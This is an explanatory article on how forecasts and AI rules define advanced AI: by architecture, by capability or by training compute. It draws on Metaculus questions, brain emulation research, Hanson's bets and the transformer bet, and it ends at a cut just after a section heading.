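# Defining advanced AI by architecture, capability or training cost in forecasts and rules

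## Three ways to define advanced AI, and what a definition must do

Forecasters and lawmakers who deal with advanced artificial intelligence must first say which systems they mean. Someone who predicts human-level AI by 2040 needs a definition clear enough for people to agree, in 2040, whether such AI exists. A legislature that wants to place duties on the developers of the most powerful systems needs a definition that separates them from other software developers. There is no standard definition. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, lists 101 definitions for 69 terms, including "strong AI", "frontier model" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work).

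Suppose a model is a transformer, a type of neural network. It answers questions in plain language, writes working software and passes the exams that doctors and lawyers sit. Training it took 6.3 × 10^24 arithmetic operations on rented chips. Any of these facts could be used to define advanced AI. An architecture-based definition classifies a system by how it is built. A capability-based definition classifies it by what it can do, however it is built. An input-based definition classifies it by what went into making it, such as computation or money.

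The definitions may stop covering the same systems when the technology changes. If a rival company reaches the same exam results with a different kind of network, a definition based on the transformer no longer covers all the leading systems, while one based on exam results still does. If researchers find a way to train an equally able model with a tenth of the arithmetic, a definition based on the amount of training computation can miss that model.

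Many real definitions mix these elements. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a US executive order of October 2023 described a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its training method, its size and its strong performance at tasks that endanger security. Joining such elements with "and" makes the category narrower than joining them with "or".

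### Designs

The imagined model is a product of deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's leading systems. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe a model as a large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called an architecture. During training, a computer runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to improve the outputs. Deep learning trains neural networks this way, using many layers that each feed their results to the next. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is one architecture for such networks. Its central mechanism, attention, calculates for each word in a text how relevant the other words are to it.

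Models with the same architecture can differ in almost every other way. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, uses the original 2017 transformer as a worked example. That model, which translated sentences, had 213 million parameters and took about 7 × 10^18 operations to train. The imagined model took some 900,000 times as many. A definition that required only a transformer architecture would put the two in the same class.

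Older forecasts were often based on quite different designs, such as whole brain emulation, which is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain from a detailed scan of it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches the original brain's outputs, whereas an emulation produces them through the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but it will probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Deciding whether a system is an emulation therefore requires examining its internal processes as well as its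 outputs.

"Neuromorphic" has two meanings. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for The Uncertain Future, a web tool for building one's own AI forecast, describes "neuromorphic AI" as software that models the human brain in enough detail to duplicate general intelligence. Its programmers would copy the brain's features without needing to fully understand how the result worked. Engineers usually use the word for a kind of chip. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys such chips, in which artificial neurons exchange brief pulses called spikes and memory sits beside the computing circuits. Intel's Hala Point machine has 1.15 billion of these neurons across 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, and they need not copy any part of a human brain.

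Engineers have also begun to combine neuromorphic hardware with conventional AI models. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites work that ran language models on several Loihi 2 chips, and *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) presents a processor for both ordinary deep networks and spiking ones. A language model on a Loihi 2 runs on neuromorphic hardware, but it is not neuromorphic AI in the forecasters' sense, because nobody copied it from a brain. If a forecast or rule uses "neuromorphic" without specifying the sense, it is unclear whether it covers such a model.

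### Counting the arithmetic

Developers spend computation, or compute, at two different times. Training compute is the arithmetic that goes into making a model, and inference compute is the arithmetic that goes into each use of it. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For a transformer language model, the standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

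A token is a word or a piece of one. The imagined model has 70 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The six comes from two steps. Running the model forward over one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives four operations per parameter for this pass, two to calculate the changes to a layer's own parameters and two to carry the error back to the previous layer.

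The rule is approximate but usable. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked it on Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The rule gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a fuller calculation that allowed for long training texts. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token, the rule counts only the active parameters.

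The other method, based on hardware, multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. With 4,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 operations per second and run at 40% of that, the imagined training run would last about 46 days. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design where it can, since the achieved speed is often a guess. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators because it works for any training technique and exposes less of a company's design. They say the two methods differ by a factor of two at most. That difference is much smaller than the range between models, but it matters near a legal threshold. The imagined model, for example, is within a factor of two of the 10^25 operations above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

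Inference needs only the forward pass, about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token here. The model would have to process 45 trillion tokens in use before inference compute equaled training compute. But developers can now improve a model's answers by having it work longer on each question, which does not change its training compute. Erben and colleagues list this practice among the reasons the link between training compute and ability has weakened.

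### Measuring ability

Most people care about what an AI system can do, but this is harder to measure than training compute. Capability is usually measured with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks or questions with a score. Once the leading systems all score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them, a condition called saturation. Heim and Koessler observe that a developer might also escape a rule by lowering a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much weaker, whereas cutting training compute generally does make it weaker. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but the Institute for Law & AI notes in its paper on frontier models that capabilities generally cannot be measured until the model exists. A rule about how companies may train a model therefore cannot easily depend on testing its capabilities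 first.

For these reasons lawmakers often settle for a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what concerns them. Training compute is an indirect proxy for risk. According to Heim and Koessler, it correlates with a model's prediction error, which correlates with the model's capabilities, which in turn correlate with risk, and each of these correlations is imperfect. They conclude that compute is a very crude proxy for risk and defend using it only as a first filter to select models for closer examination, with safety measures chosen on the basis of later tests.

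### What a legal definition needs

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) draws six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US legal principles and good drafting practice. A definition must not be over-inclusive, covering cases that the law's purpose does not call for, or under-inclusive, missing cases that it does. It must be precise enough that people can tell whether a given case falls under it, and non-experts should in principle be able to understand and apply it. These two requirements rest on the principle of legal certainty and, in the United States, on a doctrine under which courts may strike down a law if people "must necessarily guess at its meaning". A definition should also be practicable, meaning that applying it takes little effort and only ordinary information, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

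An over-broad definition can hinder oversight, as New York City found. The city council created a task force on "automated decision systems" in 2017, and one city agency objected that the definition might cover spreadsheet formulas. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), the task force narrowed its aim over its eighteen-month term from examining the city's use of such systems to deciding which systems to oversee.

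Schuett applied his requirements to existing definitions of "AI" and then to definitions by technical approach, by application and by capability. His verdicts, which he calls subjective, were these:

| Requirement | The term "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
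| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

The term "AI" meets these requirements least well. Many definitions rely on a comparison with human intelligence, which is itself a disputed idea, or on the pursuit of goals, which also covers harmless game-playing programs. Some also exclude systems that are dangerous because they fail. For example, a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians might not count as intelligent, because it does not achieve its goals.

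A single technique is easy to identify but is a poor indicator of risk. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, can produce a robot that behaves unsafely or a harmless chess program. A list of many techniques would cover some risky systems that a single technique misses, but it would also cover more harmless ones. Capabilities have the same problem, since an industrial robot and a vending machine can both manipulate physical objects.

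Schuett instead proposes starting with the risk that lawmakers want to reduce and defining the law's scope by the combination of factors that cause it. His example is a rule for law enforcement facial recognition systems that rely on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). Specifying both the application and the technique excludes many systems that either criterion would cover alone. To the objection that courts handle vague words all the time, he replies that vagueness comes in degrees and that "AI" is an extremely vague term. Judges asked to settle its meaning would face the same problem as lawmakers.

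The approach is most convincing for systems with a known use. A general-purpose model has no single use to name, and Schuett doubts that anyone can define the generality of AGI precisely enough for a statute. He suggests naming capabilities that might lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". Read literally, that definition also covers a game-playing program that gets better by playing against itself. His favourable assessment of capability definitions also relies on simple abilities, such as moving objects, that a system either has or lacks. The broad abilities of a model like the imagined one come in degrees, so they are much harder to define precisely.

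### Forecasts, laws and the questions for both

A definition has to meet fewer requirements in a forecast than in a law. Whoever writes a forecasting question sets its resolution criteria, the conditions that decide the answer, and someone applies them once, usually with the finished system to examine. Metaculus questions that define general AI by a list of tests work this way. Nobody needs to be able to run the tests before the system exists, and a vague boundary matters only if the outcome falls on it. The Institute for Law & AI's review of terms finds definitions by social impact ill-suited to regulation because people may be able to apply them only in retrospect, but a forecast can be resolved in retrospect.

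Officials and companies must use a legal definition to classify new systems for years, and developers need to know their obligations before they spend the money. The same review calls this "ex ante clarity", which ideally means being able to tell before deployment, or even before development, whether a rule will cover a model. Courts in many countries also read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so an expert's understanding of "frontier AI" may not prevail unless the statute states it.

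Four questions help assess a definition used in a forecast or a rule. What does it cover and leave out, given its purpose? Who can measure the property it relies on, and when? How do changes in the technology affect it? Who may revise it?

A definition can fail the third question even if it remains accurate. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit" because its drafters wanted to keep them out of space. The Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. The Institute for Law & AI cites this as an example of "governance misspecification", in which a term in a law stops matching the purpose behind it.

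A forecast usually has to keep its original wording, since changing it midway changes what people predicted. Lawmakers have more freedom to revise a definition. They can fix it in a statute, which gives it democratic weight but makes it slow to change, or let an agency fill in the details and update them. The agency route is quicker, though in the United States ordinary public notice and comment still takes from several months to several years. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, US courts also no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so the Institute for Law & AI advises Congress to state explicitly that an agency may define and redefine the term.

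## Forecasts about which kind of system will reach human level first

A forecast with fixed wording can become outdated when engineers change how they build AI, especially if it names a design. Around 2008 nobody knew which design would lead to human-level AI. Some forecasters expected software copies of human brains, and others expected programs written from a theory of how intelligence works. Several tried to predict which would arrive first.

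In The Uncertain Future, the web tool for building one's own forecast, users drew one probability curve for the arrival of "neuromorphic" AI, meaning a close copy of the brain, and then another for "non-neuromorphic human-level AI". The tool's makers explained that engineers would design the non-neuromorphic kind from a successful theory of intelligence or by borrowing only the brain's broad principles. For example, a program could follow the general principles of the human cortex without copying its detailed wiring.

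The tool also offered ready-made curves based on researchers' published views. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had estimated the brain's capacity at about 10^14 operations per second, a tenth of what the fastest supercomputer of 2008 could do. The tool's makers concluded from this that the hardware already existed and only the knowledge was missing. Jeff Hawkins, who had written a book about the cortex, expected a non-neuromorphic system to come first, because he thought it was easier to understand the brain's general principles than to copy all its detail. Others made the same argument by comparison with flight, where engineers had found it easier to build an aeroplane than an artificial bird.

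The later explainer *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* uses "neuromorphic AI" differently, to mean AI that works on the same principles as the brain without being identical to it. The program Hawkins had in mind therefore counts as neuromorphic in the explainer but not in the 2008 tool. Forecasts for "neuromorphic AI" that use these two definitions may be about opposite kinds of system.

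Today's language models fit the tool's descriptions badly. They count as non-neuromorphic only because nobody copied them from a brain and the tool's makers defined that category as any AI that isn't neuromorphic. Their developers neither implemented a working theory of intelligence nor reverse-engineered the cortex. They trained large networks on large amounts of text and then tested what the networks could do. In one respect, these models resemble the tool's neuromorphic AI, whose programmers would not need to understand fully how it worked.

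### What experts expected to work

Surveys could offer respondents more than two designs to choose from. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported answers from 170 people surveyed in 2012 and 2013. The respondents came from two sets of conference participants, a Greek professional association and a list of the 100 most cited AI authors. Müller and Bostrom defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a system that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked which research approaches might contribute the most to it, and respondents could tick as many as they liked.

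| Research approach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Algorithms learned from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
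| Other methods that at least one researcher knows | 23.7% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
| Nothing will ever contribute | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian networks | 2.6% |

The shares add up to about 474%, so the average respondent ticked between four and five items. The items also mix designs (neural networks), inputs (fast hardware and large datasets) and academic disciplines (cognitive science). Today's leading systems combine neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets. Between 35% and 40% of respondents ticked each of these, but the published totals do not show how many ticked all three.

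Support for brain emulation varied widely between groups. It was chosen by 46% of participants in the conferences on artificial general intelligence and 0% of the 29 most-cited authors who replied. The conference group supplied 72 of the 170 responses, so the overall figure of 29% depends heavily on the choice of sample. Müller and Bostrom attached little weight to the list of approaches, which they called an eclectic mix. They put the question first partly to make respondents think about what high-level machine intelligence would involve before estimating its date, and they found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave.

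By 2019 the argument was about whether deep learning could be enough to reach human level. In 2019 and early 2020 the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts, 15 from machine learning and computer science and the rest from fields such as philosophy, mathematics and cognitive psychology. She defined deep learning as the end-to-end training of many-layered neural networks through differentiable steps, which means that the training program can calculate how a small change in any parameter would affect the error at the output. Her target was AI that performs like average adults on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. She acknowledged that no such tests existed, so each expert could choose which abilities to consider.

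The experts named 40 limitations of deep learning. Cremer also identified five issues that optimists and pessimists both cited to support their positions: abstraction, generalisation, causal models of the world, long-term planning, and the need to learn by intervening in a real environment. Optimists thought that more computation and data might produce new skills and that researchers might already have all the basic insights. Pessimists, who often argued from animal intelligence, thought essential ideas were missing and scaling up would be infeasible or inefficient. One of the 40 limitations was a poor ability to construct sentences by grammatical rules, which language models overcame within a few years.

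The experts also disagreed about what deep learning was. Cremer warned that the term might soon refer to different algorithms from those they had discussed. If so, a prediction that deep learning will suffice becomes easier to fulfil, because techniques added later would also count as deep learning.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, opened the question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* on 6 November 2016. By late 2025, 434 people had submitted forecasts, and they gave emulation a 1.3% chance of reaching human level first.

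The full criteria appear under the heading *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*. The answer is yes if someone creates a viable ("functioning, lasting, sane, etc.") emulated human before another form of human-level digital intelligence exists. The emulation must directly simulate the connectome, the brain's wiring diagram, along with whatever physical detail proves necessary. The competing system can have any design, but it must equal or surpass "most or all core human cognitive capabilities".

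So a question about architecture contains a loose definition of capability. If psychologists agreed on twenty core capabilities, a system with eleven of them would satisfy "most", while "all" would require twenty, and years might pass between the two. The criteria do not list the capabilities or name anyone to test for them, whereas other Metaculus questions list specific tests. The vagueness has little effect on a forecast of which kind of system will reach human level first, because emulation is so far behind that almost any reading gives the same answer, but it would matter much more in a forecast of when that will happen.

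The person who maintained the question changed the rules on 20 October 2018. If neither an emulation nor a rival exists before 1 January 2060, the question now resolves as "ambiguous" and no longer as "no". This changes what the percentage means. Take a forecaster who sees a 2% chance that emulation comes first by 2060, a 48% chance that another kind of AI does, and a 50% chance of neither. Under the old rule the right forecast was 2%. Under the new rule the "neither" cases drop out, and the right forecast becomes:

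2% ÷ (2% + 48%) = 4%

The number has doubled even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about brains or computers. A chart that covers the periods before and after the edit mixes two different quantities.

In June 2020 Matthew Barnett, a forecaster and AI researcher, asked about the same contest from the other side in *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* (Barnett 2020). He set the question to close at the end of 2099. In November 2025 the community's forecast, from 274 people, was 95%. About a year earlier the median had also been 95%, but the mean was 84.8%, so a minority must have given much lower figures.

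"First AGI" also requires a capability definition here, and "based on" needs a rule for systems with several parts. Suppose a program proves theorems by having a neural network suggest each step and ordinary hand-written software check it. Most people would call that system deep learning with a tool attached. If the hand-written part did most of the reasoning and the network only recognised the symbols on the page, most people would call it hand-written software with a neural network attached. For systems between these two, it is not obvious whether "based on deep learning" applies. Cremer's definition does not settle these cases, because "end-to-end" training describes only the network, not the whole system.

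Adding the two forecasts gives only a rough estimate that about 4% is left for every other route, because they have different deadlines and describe the target differently, and because the two outcomes can overlap. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, software for brain modelling now supports automatic differentiation, which developers use to train deep networks, so researchers can fit a model to recorded brain activity. Someone who took the wiring of a human brain and fitted millions of unknown connection strengths in this way would have built an emulation by deep learning. If it were the first human-level system, both questions could resolve as yes.

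### Hanson's bets on emulations

The economist Robin Hanson has bet money on emulations. His book *The Age of Em* describes a society of emulated people, or "ems", who arrive before any other strong AI. On his blog, Hanson published the terms of an even-odds bet with Joshua Fox about which kind of AGI will dominate first. The loser pays whatever $3,000 invested in a broad US share index at the time of the bet is worth when the bet is settled.

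Hanson and Fox settle their bet at the first moment when non-biological general intelligence of at least human level controls more computing power than ordinary biological humans do, regardless of who built the first human-level system. They measure computing power in gate operations per second, where a gate is the basic switching element of a chip, and count human brains at an equivalent rate. Hanson wins if emulation-based AGI controls most of the machines' share at that moment, and Fox wins otherwise.

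The bet between Hanson and Fox can produce a different winner from the Metaculus question. Suppose a language model matches people at nearly all cognitive work in 2030, but companies keep it on a small share of the world's computers. Emulations arrive in 2045, spread quickly, and run most of the computers by 2050. The Metaculus question would resolve as "no" in 2030, and Hanson would win his bet in 2050. The results differ only because the winning capability is different, and every forecast of this kind has to specify one. Müller and Bostrom chose ability in most professions, Cremer chose tests of cognitive ability, and Hanson and Fox chose control of computers.

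Control of computing power is hard to measure because nobody knows how many gate operations are equivalent to a brain. The two men must multiply whatever figure they adopt by about eight billion people. An estimate a thousand times as high would make the total from human brains a thousand times as high, and could delay the decision by years.

Hanson and Fox foresaw some of these difficulties. The bet is void if its terms "make little sense then", for example if it becomes too hard to say whether an intelligence is general or human-level, whether it is based on emulation, or which devices control which others. They agreed to tolerate modest ambiguity. On 16 August, after the original post, they added a clause for designs in between. It describes a spectrum from an emulation of the specific cell connections in a particular human brain to general algorithms of the sort then typical of AI journals.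 The winner is whoever's end is closer to what happens.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, who offered him a separate bet, saw no need for such a clause and thought the difference between an em and a brain-inspired design "plenty clear enough" to do without much work on a formal definition. The difference is clear at the two ends, but some systems could fall between them. If engineers copied the wiring of one person's cortex into a network and then trained it on text until most of the connection strengths had changed, the system would be near Hanson's end in its wiring but near Fox's in its training. The clause requires a judge to compare distances but doesn't specify whether wiring or training should count for more.

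Hanson's reason for expecting emulations is economic. He compares the human mind to bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes, which have all accumulated many details adapted to one another. Redesigning such a system from scratch is very expensive, so people usually adapt the old one or transfer most of its contents to a new framework. Because the world economy has adapted to many details of human minds, he expects artificial minds that can inherit those details wholesale to have a strong competitive advantage.

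Language models complicate this argument. They also inherit a great deal from people, since they learn from human writing, and they can work with existing human languages, laws and software. Zanichelli and colleagues would count this as imitating the mind's outputs, not copying its inner workings, but it gives some of the benefit Hanson described without a brain scan. His premise that inherited detail is valuable may be right even if his prediction fails, because the bet covers only one way of inheriting it, through the connections between cells.

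Hanson made a similar bet with Barnett. In autumn 2024, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning on Barnett's question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. The question contrasts ems with "de novo AGI", meaning AGI built from scratch. This wording has the same gap, since engineers could start from part of a real brain and build the rest. According to the explainer on whole brain emulation, Hanson still believed in 2024 that ems would come before other forms of cheap AGI. An expensive AGI could therefore come first without proving that version of his view wrong.

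### How close brain emulation is

The low odds on emulation fit the state of the research. An emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of how its cells behave, and a model that combines the two. Zanichelli and colleagues found complete wiring maps only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, the junctions between neurons. In a similar volume of human cortex, researchers had identified about 16,000 cells but fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons by hand.

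Recording neural activity is further behind. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. Researchers have reached about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the nervous system in *C. elegans*. These recordings are usually too slow to catch individual spikes and last minutes or hours. Researchers rarely have both recordings and a wiring map from the same animal. They also don't know which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues list hormones, glial cells and the molecules that adjust how neurons respond among the possibilities. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

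Computing power is a smaller obstacle to brain emulation than data. By one estimate, simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons would take about 10^14 operations per second, which a single modern chip can supply. The simulation would also need one to two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip holds. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary, identifies the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier. It projects that the cost of mapping one neuron will fall from about $16,000 in 1986 towards $1 by 2030, and gives budgets of $1 billion for a whole mouse brain and $100 billion for a human one.

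Those figures assume a great deal of automation. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, which estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that having people check the tracing would cost a further $7–21 billion. The Allen Institute, a research organisation that contributed to the 2025 assessment, says emulation of a human brain is "likely a few decades away".

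In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fruit fly that walked, turned and groomed its antennae. A model of 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million synapses, with wiring taken from a real fly, controlled it. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, loses some of the total over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the model cannot form a memory because it has no rules for changing its connections with experience.

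In September, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system that Google made with the research institute HHMI Janelia and other partners. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, and hobbyists soon connected it to video games, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined these projects and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". He wrote that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of the Beat Saber demonstration said that it was overtrained on a single track and did not generalise to others.

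These flies also show that emulation comes in degrees. Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models from 0 to 3 on each of ten dimensions, including the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons, the realism of each neuron, and plasticity (the ability of connections to change). A model can score well on wiring but 0 on plasticity. A human emulation like that might talk sensibly but remember nothing from one minute to the next. The Metaculus criteria require an emulated human to be "functioning" and "lasting", and forecasters could disagree about whether this one qualifies.

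### What counts as "Transformer-like"

Mixed designs are still hypothetical in the contest between emulations and other AI, but designs that mix the transformer with other architectures are already on the market. Jonathan Frankle, then a computer scientist at Harvard, and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech made a bet about how long the transformer would dominate. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a page on a play-money prediction market, gives the proposition that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like model" will still have the best results in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing". Frankle bet for it and Rush bet against it. The code for the bet's web page, srush's *transformers-bet*, dates from March 2022.

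Rush had been impressed by S4, a "state space" model that he considered closer in spirit to older recurrent networks than to the transformer. He also wanted to believe that a small laboratory could still invent something radically new. But by October 2022 he expected to lose. He told the Stanford linguist Chris Potts in *Podcast episode* (2022) that anyone who trains a very large model has to plan years ahead and will avoid major changes. He also expected chipmakers to build hardware to suit the transformer, making alternatives harder to explore.

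The alternatives attract engineers because attention requires a lot of computation. For each token, a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens available to it, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to mix the values. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text 100 times as long needs 10,000 times as many. A recurrent or state-space model instead keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it at each token. Computation then grows only in proportion to length, but the summary cannot hold everything. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Challenging Quadratic Attention* as a basic limit on how much such models can recall.

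The two designs are closer mathematically than their names suggest. If engineers leave out the step that makes the weights add up to one, they can regroup the calculation for token t, where q, k and v are the query, key and value and the sum runs over all tokens s up to t:

Σ (q_t · k_s) v_s = q_t (Σ k_sᵀ v_s)

On the left, the model compares the current query with every earlier key, as attention does. On the right, the sum in brackets is a table of numbers. Each token adds a term to the sum, but the table stays the same size, as in a recurrent network. Both sides give the same output, so a rule that accepts attention and rejects recurrence has to specify whether this method, called "linear attention", qualifies.

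Many recent models combine attention with recurrent layers. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, released one with 7 billion parameters in March 2026, described in *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026). Nathan Lambert, who worked on it, reported in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* that models with three recurrent layers for every attention layer did better in scaling experiments than models with only one kind. The hybrid was about twice as efficient to train as its transformer predecessor. After further training, it did better than that predecessor on tests of knowledge but worse on extended reasoning. Lambert also lists Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano as hybrids.

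Forecasters on Manifold have written several rules that could decide whether such a model is still a transformer. *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* requires self-attention or a close approximation, but allows recurrent layers and methods that produce many tokens at once. *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* requires a new design to differ from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks. By contrast, "a significant fusion" of a transformer with other components is enough for *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*.

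The table applies these rules and Rush's remarks to four kinds of language model. A diffusion model starts with noise or blanks and refines the whole text over several passes. The network that refines it may consist of transformer blocks.

| Is it transformer-like? | Rush's remarks | Multimodal model, 2027 | Language modelling by 2026 | Significant advancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of transformer experts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
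| Attention with recurrent layers | Not settled | Yes | Probably | No, if the fusion is significant |
| State-space model without attention | No | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Diffusion model with transformer blocks | Unsure | Yes | Probably not | No |

Only the mixture of experts is classified the same way throughout. A Manifold user who asked Rush about it reported his view that a mixture of transformers is still a transformer. Rush told Potts that he would have to talk to Frankle about diffusion.

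Even the word "hybrid" varies in meaning. In October 2025 Fichtl and colleagues found no model with a known alternative architecture in the top ten of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. By May 2026 hybrids had reached the top five of its web development list and the top twenty for text. But the hybrids that Fichtl and colleagues name, such as DeepSeek-V4 and Gemma 4, combine full attention with forms of attention that use less compute and cover only part of the text. These models are much easier to call transformer-like than a model that is three-quarters recurrent.

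Engineers have a reason to build mixed designs. Attention recalls exact details and recurrence saves computation, so a developer who can combine them gains nothing by keeping to one side of a forecaster's boundary. The same is true of a brain modeller who fits a wiring map by gradient descent. Mixed designs are therefore among the systems that progress is most likely to produce, and they are the ones that a forecasting question with only two categories handles worst.

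A judge also needs to know how the leading models work, and their developers often keep that secret. In 2026, Lambert guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three leading closed model families used recurrent layers. The Manifold question on multimodal models will stay open until someone provides information about the winner's architecture. The Frankle–Rush proposition has no such provision and does not specify which benchmarks make up "most benchmarked tasks".

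Forecasts on the bet have differed widely. In November 2025, 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024) put the chance at 98%, up from 72% about a year earlier. Manifold's market on the bet was at 64% in April 2026. The gap may reflect the different dates and forecasters rather than the wording, though Manifold users had asked in the comments whether hybrids counted. Frankle is very likely to win on 1 January 2027 if they do. Otherwise, the result could depend on designs that the leading companies have not published.

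## Metaculus questions that define general AI by a list of tests

Forecasters can avoid arguments about designs by listing tests that an AI system must pass. Metaculus opened two such questions in 2020, and each has attracted more than 1,500 forecasters. The weaker question, by the Metaculus user Anthony (2020), is called *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* and has four tests that a typical college-educated person could pass easily. The stronger question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), has four harder tests that at least some humans can pass.

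| Type of test | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | At least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | An average of at least 90% across the subjects of the MMLU test |
| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT | At least 90% on the interview-level problems of the APPS test |
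| Action | All 24 rooms of the game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assembly of a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, or an equivalent |

In a Turing test, judges converse with people and a program and try to identify the program. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest, reserved its silver medal for a program that could pass as human in typed conversation. The strong question's test is "adversarial" because judges must ask difficult questions designed to expose the program.

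A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve using common sense. In "the jug would not fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", "it" means the jug, but if "tall" becomes "low", "it" means the cupboard. For the SAT, a US university entrance exam, the system sees only images of the pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. In Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game, it sees only the screen and uses the standard controls. The 100-hour limit makes the game a test of how fast the system learns as well as how well it plays.

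MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. APPS contains programming problems, and a solution counts only if it passes every check. The system gets one attempt at each problem, so it cannot write many programs and submit the best.

Metaculus has relaxed the MMLU condition. An older wording, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* still uses, required both a 90% average and at least 75% in every subject. By March 2026 only the 90% average remained, according to a copy of the question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. A model that averages 93% but scores 70% in one subject would fail the older condition and pass the newer one.

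### One system and three ways to resolve

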